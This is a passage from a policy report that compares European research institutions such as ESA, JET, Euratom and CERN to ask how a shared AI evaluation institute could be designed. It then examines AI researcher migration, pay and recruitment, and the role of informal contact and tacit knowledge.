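Fair return therefore helps to keep members paying, but it has at least two drawbacks. First, the best supplier may lose a contract because of its nationality. Suppose a German firm offers a component for €8 million and a firm in a country with a low coefficient offers it for €10 million. An agency that chooses the second firm spends an extra €2 million to keep a member satisfied. Second, fair return makes it harder to cancel work. When ELDO tried to save money in 1968 by cutting back Italy's test satellite, Italy demanded technically similar work in compensation. France and Germany eventually offered Italian industry the chance to build a motor for their Symphonie satellite, provided its bid was competitive.

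It's harder to say how much the rule harms Europe's space industry overall. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, called on ESA to scrap it in a 2024 report for the EU, according to European Spaceflight's *EU Report Advocates for Scrapping ESA Geo-Return Policy*. CEPS's *Building a European competitive edge in space* (2026) attributes Europe's weak position in space to a wider fragmentation of institutions, finance and industry, along with low budgets and underdeveloped private capital markets. Bruegel's *Can Europe make its space launch industry competitive* credits part of America's success to NASA's switch to fixed-price contracts, which gave companies a reason to cut costs. Europe could have made the same switch without changing the rule, so the rule is probably only one cause of its gap with America.

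ESA has kept the geo-return principle but now applies it more loosely. In its competition to develop new launchers, companies can form whatever consortia they like, and the agency balances the returns by other means, according to European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”*.

An AI testing institute would award few large contracts, so its members would be more likely to argue about staff posts. If it had 100 technical staff, a country that paid 2% of the budget could claim two posts. Such quotas would do more harm than in a space agency, because very few people can do the work and the institute would have no large supply chain to hide a weak hire. EMBL's way of giving members a return looks more suitable, since it hires on merit and its members benefit when staff leave.

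### A fusion machine without a home

The Joint European Torus (JET) was an experiment to show that nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun, could produce significant amounts of energy on Earth. It needed a much larger machine than any European laboratory had. A design team began work at Culham, England, in 1973 and completed a conceptual design in 1975. Governments then spent about two years arguing over where to build it.

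The European Commission proposed building JET at Ispra, its own research centre in northern Italy. Britain, France and Germany opposed this, Italy would not give way, and ministers failed to agree in February 1976. By March 1977 they had narrowed the choice to Culham and Garching, near Munich, but some countries refused to choose a site until they had settled how to run the project, as the British energy minister Alex Eadie explained to MPs (Hansard, 1977). That summer, Europhysics News' *Waiting for JET* (1977) reported that there was still no decision, although physicists had hoped European leaders would make one at a meeting in June. By then an MP was asking who would pay the design team after the end of that month.

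Ministers finally chose Culham in October 1977. Building the machine went much better than choosing the site. JET produced its first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place, in June 1983. The Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics, which runs the Garching laboratory, credits JET with the first controlled release of fusion energy, in 1991. In 1997 JET produced 16 megawatts of fusion power, or 65% of the power used to heat the plasma. It ran until 2023.

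Europe's atomic energy community, Euratom, paid about 80% of JET's costs, and the British host and the other national partners paid the rest. The partners also agreed on a staffing rule that caused trouble for decades. Staff from the UK Atomic Energy Authority stayed on British salaries, while those from other countries became temporary Euratom employees and earned much more, often for the same work. The British staff went to court and lost in 1987, but in 1996 a European court found the difference in treatment unlawful. In 2004, five years after the joint undertaking ended, it ordered the Commission to pay compensation.

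JET produced good science anyway, so unequal pay does not necessarily ruin a project. But JET had little competition for its staff, because few other places had a similar machine. An AI tester on the lower salary could get a job at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A shared institute staffed by people on loan from national agencies would have JET's pay problem from its first day, with British staff on doubled civil service pay and German staff under the ban on better treatment.

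### Euratom's rivals and inspectors

Euratom is usually remembered as a disappointment. Six states founded it in 1958 to develop nuclear power, and each contributed a fixed share of a research budget of about $215 million for the first five years. It set up research centres in Italy, Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands. But its members also treated nuclear technology as a matter of national prestige and industrial policy. France spent heavily on its own reactor design, while German companies turned to American ones. Euratom's own reactor project, ORGEL, found no buyers. After the second five-year programme ended in 1967, the members could not agree on a third and approved only short-term budgets for several years.

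The same treaty gave Euratom a second job. Its inspectors still check that civilian nuclear material has not gone missing or been diverted to another purpose. Under Article 81, they have access at all times to the places, data and people they need. If an operator refuses, the Commission can ask the president of the European Court of Justice for an order, and in urgent cases can issue one itself. The Commission can also impose penalties for infringements, up to withdrawing the nuclear material. Material set aside for defence is exempt, so France could accept the system and still build nuclear weapons.

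Euratom's inspection probably succeeded where its research failed because its members were not competing over inspection. A French reactor designer gained nothing from a better German reactor, but every country had an interest in knowing that its neighbours' uranium was accounted for. The United States did too, and when it agreed in 1958 to supply Euratom with enriched uranium, it accepted Euratom's inspectors in place of its own. So a foreign government that controlled a sensitive technology was willing to rely on European inspectors, but the United States was encouraging European integration at the time, and the current administration is not.

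### Which features made the difference?

The clearest difference between ELDO and the successful institutions is that the successful ones had someone with authority over how the parts fitted together. ECMWF runs one forecasting system, and CNES ran Ariane. Work can still be spread widely if one organisation controls the place where it comes together. Chatham House, a London think tank, says that more than 10,000 scientists and engineers from hundreds of universities and laboratories worked on the Large Hadron Collider. CERN cannot give orders to a university, but it owned the tunnel and the accelerator. A detector part that did not fit would have been obvious on site, whereas ELDO's rocket stages were not properly put together until they reached the launch pad.

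National rivalry also explains a good deal of the difference. In Krige's account, countries would put a European programme ahead of their own in particle physics but not in space, where collaboration was optional. Collaboration was optional in nuclear power too. EMBL and ESA nevertheless survived alongside strong national laboratories and space programmes. EMBL gave its members people they could use at home, and ESA let them choose their projects. Rivalry therefore threatens a shared body mainly when it makes the same product as its members. It could threaten a shared AI testing institute, because Britain, France and Germany all have or are building institutes that would compete with it for the same few experts.

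Stable funding based on national income is the feature of CERN that people most often want to copy. It may be necessary, but it clearly isn't enough. Euratom had fixed shares and five-year budgets, and ELDO had agreed shares, but both failed. Ariane succeeded with very uneven funding, in which the country that wanted the rocket most paid for most of it.

ECMWF benefited from a narrow task, and Euratom's research programme suffered from trying to cover too much. ELDO also had a narrow task, building one rocket, but it lacked a user. A committee of officials admitted in 1968 that governments had approved the first Europa rocket "without stating why this rocket was necessary". Weather services, by contrast, would have noticed within hours if ECMWF had stopped work. For an evaluation institute, the equivalent user would be a ministry or regulator that had already said what it would do with a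 bad result.

An institution's location seems to matter less than disputes over choosing it. CERN has one main site, but EMBL works in six places, and ECMWF now has its headquarters in Reading, its computers in Bologna and more staff in Bonn. JET's site was good, but there was no agreed way to choose it, which delayed the project by two years. A founding treaty could name the site, or at least specify who will choose it and by when.

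In this group, controlling the final product and having a committed user most consistently separated the institutions that succeeded from those that failed. Proposals may concentrate on money, site and scope because these are easier to write into a treaty.

### How far this applies to AI

Six cases are too few to separate these causes, especially as several usually occurred together. The cases are also an unusual selection, because five lasted for decades and institutions that governments discussed but never founded seldom get an official history. Survival is weak evidence of success, because governments rarely close an international organisation. Krige describes ELDO as one of the first European scientific or technical bodies to be shut down. Many of the accounts come from the institutions or people they paid. ESA commissioned its own history, for example, though that history still criticises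 ELDO harshly.

AI differs from these fields most obviously in its speed.

| Project | First proposal or design work | First results | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | 1949 | 1957, first accelerator | 8 |
| EMBL | 1962 | 1980, work that later won a Nobel Prize | 18 |
| ECMWF | 1967 | 1979, operational forecasts | 12 |
| ELDO | 1960 | No satellite in orbit by 1973 | None |
| JET | 1973 | 1983, first plasma | 10 |
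| Ariane | 1972 | 1979, first flight | 7 |

Anthropic launched three versions of Mythos in under five months of 2026. If an institute proposed today moved as fast as Ariane, the fastest project in the table, it would produce its first results in 2033. An AI institute could be faster because it doesn't need a tunnel and, as Chatham House points out, computing clusters can grow in modules. But much of the delay at EMBL and JET came from negotiations between governments, which better hardware would not shorten.

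A pooled institution can move faster once it exists. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast, an AI model trained on ECMWF's archive of past weather, beat the centre's own forecasts on most measures. ECMWF was running an experimental AI model before the end of that year and made one operational in February 2025. It could do this because it already had the staff, data and computers.

Another difference is who owns what is being studied. CERN makes its own particle collisions, so nobody could cut off its supply. An AI institute would study private companies' products and, as Chatham House warns, would depend on what those companies shared.

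Euratom's inspectors are a better precedent for AI evaluation than CERN because they enter facilities that companies own. The treaty also made Euratom the legal owner of the most sensitive nuclear material, while letting companies use it, but no European government could plausibly claim to own an American model's weights. Nuclear inspectors also have an easier measurement to make, since they can weigh uranium and compare the result with the operator's records. AI evaluators have no declared quantity of dangerous capability to check.

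Of the differences between CERN and an AI evaluation institute, secrecy may be the hardest to manage with many members. CERN could admit a new country without worrying about leaks because it publishes its results. An institute that tested a model like Mythos 5 would hold working attacks on common software, and perhaps ways to bypass the model's safeguards. If every member could see everything, each new member would give developers and the US government another reason to refuse the institute access. Restricting the findings to a few members would leave the others paying for work they were not allowed to read. Euratom partly solved this problem by giving access to its inspectors, who are bound to professional secrecy, rather than to the member states. An AI institute could do the same, but its members would have to accept conclusions without seeing all the evidence.

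## What makes AI researchers move, stay or return?

A government that wants a testing team has to recruit people who could work in almost any rich country. China now employs about 37% of leading AI researchers, more than any other country, and the United States employs 32%. These figures come from The Economist, which randomly sampled 600 papers from NeurIPS 2025, the largest AI research conference, and traced the education and employers of almost 4,000 authors. By its country counts, Britain has about 4% and the EU's members together have just under 10%.

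"Leading" here means having a paper accepted at the conference, which took 5,290 of 21,575 submissions that year, according to KrASIA. The Economist borrowed the method, which treats the country of a person's first degree as their country of origin, from MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed. A stricter definition gives quite different results. MacroPolo (2019) based its "top 1%" on the 113 authors whose papers NeurIPS had chosen for oral presentation. In 2022 Chinese institutions employed 28% of all the authors sampled, but Negele and colleagues put China's share of top talent that year at about 12%, apparently because they used a narrower group. They put Britain's share at 8%, the same as all of continental Europe's.

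All of these counts miss people who don't publish. The Economist points out that American talent is increasingly concentrated in secretive companies, while Chinese academics often need conference papers to be promoted. A security specialist at Anthropic who has never written a paper would not appear in any of them, though a testing institute might want that person more than most NeurIPS authors.

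### Who leaves, and when

The share of NeurIPS authors who had taken their first degree in China rose from 29% in 2019 to half in 2025. About a third of these graduates were still in China in 2019, compared with 68% in 2025. Among those who went abroad for a graduate degree, the share who had returned rose from 12% to 28%.

But researchers who have settled in America mostly remain. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracked 100 Chinese-origin researchers who were working at US institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still in the country, ten had gone to China and three were elsewhere. Both findings make sense if people mainly choose a country when they finish their training and then settle there. Governments would then find it easier to recruit someone finishing a doctorate than a professor with a house and children at school.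 A few departures can still matter, since one of the ten who went to China was Yang Zhilin, who founded the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers a far broader group, using data from the company Zeki on people outside China who have produced AI research, datasets or models. It measures net flow (arrivals minus departures). The published figures are 12-month averages that appear to count people per month, so the last column shows them multiplied by twelve.

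| Country | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Net flow, monthly average | Implied net flow over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | +26.0 | +312 |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | +5.2 | +62 |
| France | 18,820 | +0.1 | +1 |
| Australia | 14,540 | −1.8 | −21 |
| Germany | 48,520 | −2.4 | −29 |
| Singapore | 6,610 | −2.6 | −31 |
| Canada | 31,450 | −7.1 | −85 |
| India | 50,460 | −16.9 | −203 |

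America's monthly net gain of AI specialists has fallen from a peak of 324.6 in 2022. Stanford HAI's best-known finding is that moves to the United States by AI specialists have fallen 89% since 2017, and Fortune (2026) also reported this as a drop in arrivals. But the mobility data measure net flow, so some of the fall may come from more people leaving.

Germany's net loss is about 0.06% of its AI authors and inventors, so a general brain drain is unlikely to stop it from hiring forty testers. The net figure could still hide a loss of senior researchers, because a country that loses ten of them and gains ten students has a net flow of zero.

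### Could Europe call its researchers home?

A memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and partner organisations is optimistic about this. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, write that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries outside the United States and China. They conclude that a group of such countries, with enough money and an inspiring project, might "call home" a large proportion of the leading researchers. (The match with Sheehan and Zhuang's 87 is a coincidence.)

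The number depends heavily on the word "or", because the memo counts anyone who met either condition among the 100 most-cited people with the "machine learning" tag on Google Scholar in October 2025. A Briton who moved to California thirty years ago counts, and so does an American professor in Toronto. The memo doesn't give the number of the 87 who already work outside the two countries, which a recruiter would need to know. Citations also build up over a career, so the list is weighted towards famous academics rather than the engineers and testers an institute would hire.

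The Economist's sample allows a rough check. About 31% of its researchers worked outside the United States and China. Of those at American institutions, roughly 35% had a Chinese first degree and another 35% had an American one. The remaining 30% or so came from elsewhere and made up about a tenth of the whole sample. By the memo's own rule, then, about 40% of leading researchers would qualify, not 87%, and three-quarters of them already work outside the two countries. Only about one in ten leading researchers could be recruited home from America. This check ignores foreigners working in China, who are probably few.

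The memo proposes staffing an institute, not building a frontier model, and for that purpose one in ten is still a lot of people. Europe has plenty of candidates abroad. Sheehan and Zhuang's figures for 2019 imply that for every three leading researchers working in Europe, about two with European first degrees were working in the United States.

### A much smaller field

Very few of these researchers work on safety or evaluation. *Still a drop in the bucket*, by ETO, a research-data project at Georgetown University, counted about 45,000 safety-related articles between 2018 and 2023, or 2% of all AI research. Of these, 30% had authors from American organisations, 18% from European ones and 12% from Chinese ones. Among the most-cited tenth of articles, the American share was 44%, the European share 17% and the Chinese share 18%.

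ETO used a very broad definition of safety and says its figures are estimates. Many of the authors it counted would be little help in testing whether GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a network. Probably only hundreds of people worldwide work full-time on the technical side of frontier AI safety, so a country could rank high in the general talent tables and still have almost nobody to hire.

The shortage is worst among senior researchers. MATS Research, which trains people for AI safety work, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They described plenty of talented juniors but too few senior researchers to supervise them. Employers therefore wanted people who needed little supervision, and they judged candidates mainly by recommendations from colleagues they trusted. These are impressions from a few interviews, and MATS runs fellowships, so it has a reason to find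 them valuable. But if the interviewees are right, money would only partly solve a new institute's hiring problem. The people with the most useful recommendations have usually worked with researchers at the leading companies and non-profits, and an official in Berlin may not know whose judgement to trust.

New graduates are easier to move, which is a reason to recruit people early, but an institute that hired only graduates would have nobody to train them.

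### Does leaving America damage a research career?

A specialist considering an offer from a European institute will want to know whether moving would harm their work. Simply comparing researchers who leave the United States with those who stay is misleading, because the best researchers get the most American job offers. Scientists who publish less after leaving might have done so even if they had stayed.

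Shulamit Kahn and Megan MacGarvie, two American economists, used a visa rule to estimate how location affects a scientist's output. Foreign students who come to the United States on a Fulbright scholarship must normally spend two years in their home country after their studies before they can return to the United States to work. In the 2008 working version of their study, Kahn and MacGarvie matched 223 Fulbright students with 223 foreign students who were free to stay. Each pair had taken a science PhD in the same university department at about the same time, where possible under the same supervisor. The Fulbright students then spent 77.9% of their observed years outside the United States, compared with 33.3% for the others, a difference caused mostly by the visa rule.

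*How Important Is U.S. Location for Research in Science?* (Kahn and MacGarvie, 2016) found a large penalty for working outside the United States among scientists in poor countries and none among those in rich ones. In slides by MacGarvie, the estimated shortfall in total publications was about three times as large for Fulbright students from a country at the 25th percentile of income as for those from one at the 75th, and it was close to zero at the 90th. The gap narrowed much less for publications in high-impact journals. Those estimates for richer countries were not statistically significant, but they were not close to zero, so a modest penalty for the best work remains possible.

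The 2008 version also found that, even in the richest countries, scientists abroad still collaborated less with Americans and were less often the last author on a paper, which in many sciences is the laboratory head's position. The disadvantage in publications was greatest for people whose background suggested they would stay in America.

The study has two weaknesses for this report's purposes. First, committees in the students' home countries choose the Fulbright scholars, who may differ from other students in ways that earlier publications don't capture. Second, the students earned their PhDs in the 1990s and early 2000s, when a good European laboratory could buy most of the equipment an American one had, whereas nobody can buy a copy of a closed model such as Mythos 5. The result is therefore more reassuring for someone who wants to do alignment research on open-weight models than for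 someone who wants to test closed ones.

China's Young Thousand Talents programme is the best-studied attempt to attract scientists with money. It began in 2010 and recruited scientists under 40 from abroad. Times Higher Education's *China’s Young Thousand Talents fails to attract ‘top’ scientists* reports that the programme offered them a tax-free payment of 500,000 yuan (about £60,000) and a research grant of 1 million to 3 million yuan. Recruits had to work in China full-time, according to Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023), whereas the wider Thousand Talents Plan often let people keep their American posts.

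Shi, Liu and Wang (2023), in *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful*, found that the recruits were good but, as a group, below the top category before they returned. After returning, they published more than peers who stayed abroad, mainly as last authors. Shi, Liu and Wang attribute the gain to more funding and bigger teams. This is almost the reverse of the Fulbright result, in which scientists abroad were less often last authors. The likely reason is that China gave its recruits laboratories to run. The comparison with peers who stayed abroad is less secure than the Fulbright one, because people chose whether to accept. Physics World's *Participants of China’s Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost* reports that very few non-Chinese researchers took part, so the programme mostly brought people home.

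### What newcomers do for a country

Researchers who move can also change the work of people around them. In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), Moser, Voena and Waldinger compared American patenting in the specialities of chemists who fled Nazi Germany with patenting in the specialities of other German chemists. Patenting increased by 31% in the émigrés' fields. The increase came from new inventors entering those fields, while established inventors became no more productive.

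Borjas and Doran found in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012) that, after 1992, American mathematicians whose specialities overlapped with those of Soviet immigrants published less, and some moved to less prestigious universities. The immigrants' papers roughly made up for the loss, so total American output grew little. Immigrants and Americans were competing for limited university posts and journal space.

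If a testing institute creates new jobs in a field with few people, as the émigré chemists' arrival did, a couple of well-known hires may persuade local students to specialise in evaluation. But if it recruits its first ten staff from the country's only strong university group, it will mostly have shifted the shortage to that group.

### How to attract a few dozen specialists

A government that needs forty specialists has more freedom than one trying to reverse a national brain drain. For example, it can afford to pay them well. If each needed an extra €200,000 a year to choose a public institute over a company, the total cost would be €8 million a year, about a tenth of the annual budget Bitkom proposes for DE-AISI. Budgets are less of an obstacle than pay rules like the German ban on better treatment.

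No causal study seems to have measured how much pay matters to AI evaluators. The Chinese programme combined a personal payment with a research grant two to six times as large, so its results can't separate the effects of the two. But they suggest that a recruit's later success depends on having research funding and people to work with. For an evaluator, the equivalent is computing power, engineers and, above all, access to new models. Losing access to models, as UK AISI did in September, removes one of the best reasons to work at an institute.

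Colleagues probably matter as much as pay, at least for the first hires. The evidence is that supervisors are scarce, according to the MATS interviews, and that émigré chemists drew others into their fields. A new institute could sensibly recruit two or three senior people first, on whatever terms they need, and let them choose the rest of the staff. It would then depend on those people and might struggle if they left.

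The evidence that mission attracts researchers is the weakest, because most of it comes from what people say about their own motives. Chinese researchers who had recently moved home told The Economist about the job market, interesting opportunities and being near their families. Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up UK AISI, attributes the institute's success to early political will, freedom to operate, funding and top talent, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Some people accept lower pay for public service, but a ministry shouldn't assume it can hire forty researchers that way.

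Family ties and the Chinese programme's failure to attract foreigners both suggest that countries should first try to recruit their own citizens abroad. This favours Germany and France, which have many of them, more than Singapore. Britain has shown that an institute can also recruit foreigners if its rules allow it.

### American visas and European money

The United States has become less welcoming, which gives other countries a chance to attract AI researchers. Since 2018, Chinese researchers in particular have faced visa delays, proposed bans on students and a series of prosecutions, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government. More recently, Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked about researchers' ties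 to China. The government also introduced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, the usual work permit for skilled foreigners. EA Crux Project's *AI Talent Concentration* lists this fee among the pressures on AI talent. A large AI company can pay it for someone it badly wants, but a small non-profit evaluator in Berkeley might not be able to, so the fee could push safety specialists abroad more than it does other AI researchers.

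An older rule may be more useful to European recruiters. Most foreign postdoctoral researchers in the United States hold a J-1 visa, which typically requires them to go home afterwards, according to IFP (2024), an American think tank that wants to relax the rule. The requirement is normally two years in the home country, as it is for Fulbright students. A German postdoc could spend those two years at DE-AISI and then return to America. The same person could join UK AISI, but would still have to spend two years in Germany before taking most American jobs. National institutes therefore have an advantage over foreign ones in recruiting their own citizens, though some recruits will leave as soon as the two years are up.

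Other governments have responded by funding recruitment. In May 2025 the European Commission launched Choose Europe, a €500 million package for 2025 to 2027. Britain announced a £54 million Global Talent Fund the following month, and Canada's budget that November included C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers. All three cover science in general, so only a fraction of the money could go to AI, and even less to AI safety.

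These sums and targets don't show that anyone has moved. Application counts are not much better evidence, because one researcher can apply to several schemes and accept none of them. Arrival counts overstate the schemes' effect, since some people would have come anyway. The most useful measure would be how many recruits are still in the country two or three years later, compared with similar applicants who narrowly missed out, but none of these schemes is old enough for that.

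The net flows for 2025 can't settle the question either. Britain gained about 62 AI authors and inventors that year and Canada lost about 85, but the British fund was only months old and the Canadian money came at the end of the year. Before then, many other things affected both countries, including the American job market.

Opinion polls are the least reliable evidence of movement. Negele and colleagues cite a 2025 *Nature* poll in which 75% of the American scientists who responded were considering moving abroad. People who want to leave are more likely to answer such a poll, and considering a move requires no commitment. That same year, slightly more AI authors and inventors moved to the United States than left it.

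### Between institutes and companies

A testing institute's biggest competitor for staff is often a company, possibly in the same city. Of the 87 Chinese-origin researchers who stayed in America, many moved from universities to companies, and 41 now work for one. UK AISI, by contrast, has hired people from Google DeepMind and other leading developers, which CEPA says helped to build trust with them.

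The institute can offer experienced researchers responsibility and a public role, but it can't match what frontier developers pay. It advertised its top job at up to £162,500, while frontier developers commonly offer experienced researchers several hundred thousand dollars a year plus shares. Researchers can also have a reason to stay with a developer if they would lose some of their shares by leaving. Those who leave and keep shares still have a financial interest in the company, which they would need to declare if they became evaluators.

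People also leave institutes for companies. Bradley, for instance, is now founding an AI start-up in San Francisco. MATS Research found that companies mostly use their existing engineers to build safety measures into products, because the work requires knowledge of their own systems. But for safety research they will consider outsiders with particular expertise, such as in evaluating large language models. An institute that trains good evaluators therefore gives them one of the few skills that companies look for in outsiders.

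After such a departure, an institute needs a few months to recruit a replacement, who then lacks the leaver's experience of earlier models. If the leaver was also one of the few people who could supervise juniors, the institute may have to slow its hiring until it finds another supervisor.

One reason not to worry much about testers leaving for companies is that they may take the institute's standards with them. They know what a convincing evaluation looks like, and they may argue for one when a product team is in a hurry. They also know whom to call at the institute. *The Effects of the Foreign Fulbright Program on Knowledge Creation* (2012), a related study by Kahn and MacGarvie of 488 scientists, offers some support for the idea that people who move keep their contacts. Fulbright students produced more articles with home-country authors and fewer with American ones, but the programme also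 increased collaboration between the two countries.

The analogy is loose, though, because those scientists could publish what they knew and write papers with old friends, while a company employee signs a confidentiality agreement and may have little say over a release. Testers could also be gentler with a company before they leave if they see it as a likely, well-paying employer. Departures probably spread the most influence when the person joins a team that makes safety decisions and the institute has enough experienced staff to carry on without them. Losing one researcher would harm a new institute with five much more than UK AISI, which has more than 100.

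It is hard to say which effect is larger because there is little data on careers in this field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes the same problem with fellowships, which are the usual way in but provide little information on how many participants stay. Institutes could help by publishing how many technical staff they hire and lose each year, and how many go to or come from AI companies. That would cost them almost nothing and would let a finance ministry see whether higher pay was keeping people.

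## How much depends on informal contact, and can it be rebuilt elsewhere?

An evaluator who knows people at an AI company can learn things that no access agreement covers. Early warning is probably the most valuable. If an engineer mentions in March that the next model is much better at hacking, a testing team can start building a harder test network before the model arrives in June. Evaluators may also hear about unpublished methods and the results of failed experiments, which researchers seldom write up. Over time, each side also learns whose word it can rely on.

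These conversations leave few records, so nobody knows how often they matter in AI. Some indirect evidence comes from hiring managers, who told MATS Research that they relied on recommendations from trusted colleagues. The work of Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI until this autumn, is a more direct example. According to a letter quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni did "cross-company work" on keeping advanced AI possible to monitor, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. A government tester who knew nobody in that circle would probably have had to wait until the work was published.

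There is much better evidence from older technologies about how this kind of tacit knowledge spreads.

### Lasers that did not work

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. The equipment cost £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he reports that nobody he spoke to had built one using written sources alone, though several had tried. They learned through visits, telephone calls and people changing laboratories. Of the twelve links through which the knowledge spread, four involved somebody moving for a long period.

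In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gave an example of what the articles left out. A scientist working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory would have built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

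Visits often failed too, because the successful laboratories did not fully understand their own lasers. One of them passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to do this found it impossible. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

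AI evaluations could easily have gaps like this. A published report might describe the tasks and scoring but leave out how long the software let the model work. A second team that chose a shorter limit would get a lower score and might wrongly conclude that its model was safer.

### Why the Glasgow team believed the Russians

Collins later studied a case in which personal contact mattered as much for trust as for technique. For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire crystals vibrated for an unusually long time after being set in motion. Physicists measure this with a quality factor, or Q, and the Russians had measured values up to 400 million. Nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million, and some Western scientists doubted the Russian results.

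In 1998 members of a Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high measurement of sapphire's quality factor (Q). But Collins (2000) reports in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* that the Glasgow team believed the Russians after only a few days, because they had seen how carefully the Russians worked. A year later the Russian physicist returned to Glasgow, and after another week he and the team measured a Q above 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team then repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

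The visitor had taught them to be patient, and also how to save time. For example, the Glasgow group had been pumping air out of the chamber for two and a half hours before each run, and he showed that half that time was enough for most purposes. Collins calls this problem "mismatched salience", in which the expert doesn't realise that something needs saying and the learner doesn't know to ask.

Between the visits, the Glasgow team spent three weeks failing to get a high value from a crystal the Russian had left them. When they told him, he replied that he had checked his notebooks and the crystal was not so good after all. They were right to go on trusting him, but an evaluator who accepted a similar explanation from a friend at an AI company might miss a real fault.

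### Copying the atomic bomb

Nuclear weapons are a harder test of the idea, because governments had enormous resources and sometimes detailed plans. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers for a chapter in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. The designers had computer programs of up to a million lines but said they still depended on judgement, which younger designers learned by working with older ones. One had tried to put this knowledge into a secret textbook and failed. Another said a new designer took five years to become useful.

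Some of these designers were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests at the time, so they had a reason to say that written knowledge was not enough. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore also looked at how long different countries took to build a bomb.

| Country | Start of programme | First test | Years | Significant contact with an earlier design team | Tried to copy an earlier bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
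| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No evidence |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No evidence |

The Soviet team had a detailed description of the American bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a spy at the Los Alamos laboratory, and still took slightly longer than the Americans to build one, which suggests that documents alone did not save much time. But the British had sent more than twenty people to work at Los Alamos, and they took longer still. Britain was short of nuclear material, and other parts of government were reluctant to release skilled staff, so the comparison does not show that the contact was useless. The British team had also not worked on every part of the project, and none of them knew, for instance, how to make a crucible that molten plutonium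 would not damage.

The first nuclear tests by the Soviet Union, France and China all worked, even though none of these countries had significant contact with an earlier design team. Contact therefore seems to save some trial and error, but not to be necessary for success. Similarly, a government that hires three people from Google DeepMind will gain what those three know and will have to work out the rest itself.

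Buyers of equipment still have to learn how to use it. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi note that even Iraq, which was among the most successful at buying equipment, needed time to learn to operate it. A ministry that buys a cluster of AI chips should expect the same. But evaluators can repeat most tests cheaply, so they can learn from their mistakes much faster than bomb designers could.

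### What scientists lose when contact stops

Economists have used wars and sudden deaths to measure how much scientists depend on each other. The First World War split scientists into two camps, and the Allies boycotted scientists from Germany and its partners after it ended. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) compares scientists who had relied on the best research from the other camp, such as American biochemists, with those who had relied on research from home, such as American biologists. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% compared with the biologists'. Scientists who depended on the top 1% of research lost at least twice as much output as those who depended on the top 3% or 5%.

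But the war delayed journals as well as stopping conversations, so the lack of informal contact explains only part of this loss. The wartime example is a better guide to what would happen if a country lost access to both new models and technical papers than to what would happen if its researchers only lacked personal contacts in San Francisco.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) comes closer to isolating the effect of individual people by studying the co-authors of 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly. The co-authors could still read everything in print, but their quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. It fell further among those who worked on similar ideas. Co-authors of scientists with good connections to the main funding agency did not lose more than others, which suggests that losing the scientist's ideas mattered more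 than losing their influence.

Research by Fabian Waldinger, who also worked on the war study, seems to point the other way. He examined the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and politically unwelcome academics, which began in 1933, and found no sign that the professors who remained became less productive when they lost colleagues in their own department, even very good ones. Onozuka (2012), in a Japanese review of Waldinger's study, reports that 13 to 18% of university researchers in the data lost their posts within two years, and that some departments lost more than half their staff while others lost nobody.

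PhD students did become less likely to publish their dissertations in a top journal, and their job prospects worsened, according to the data company Clarivate. Another version of Waldinger's study, *Peer Effects in Science*, also found that professors' output depended strongly on the quality of their co-authors, wherever those co-authors worked.

These results fit together if experienced scientists benefit mainly from people working on the same problem rather than people in nearby offices. Students benefit more from the people around them because they don't yet have contacts elsewhere. Distance still matters somewhat because it makes working together more expensive. Iaria and colleagues cite Catalini, Fons-Rosen and Gaule (2016), who found that scientists in different cities collaborated more when travel became cheaper.

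Close contact can also disadvantage outsiders. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) found in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* that after a star scientist died, collaborators published less in the star's field, but people who had never worked with the star published markedly more. The star's circle may have discouraged newcomers, perhaps without meaning to. Evaluators far from California might therefore try methods that the established groups have overlooked.

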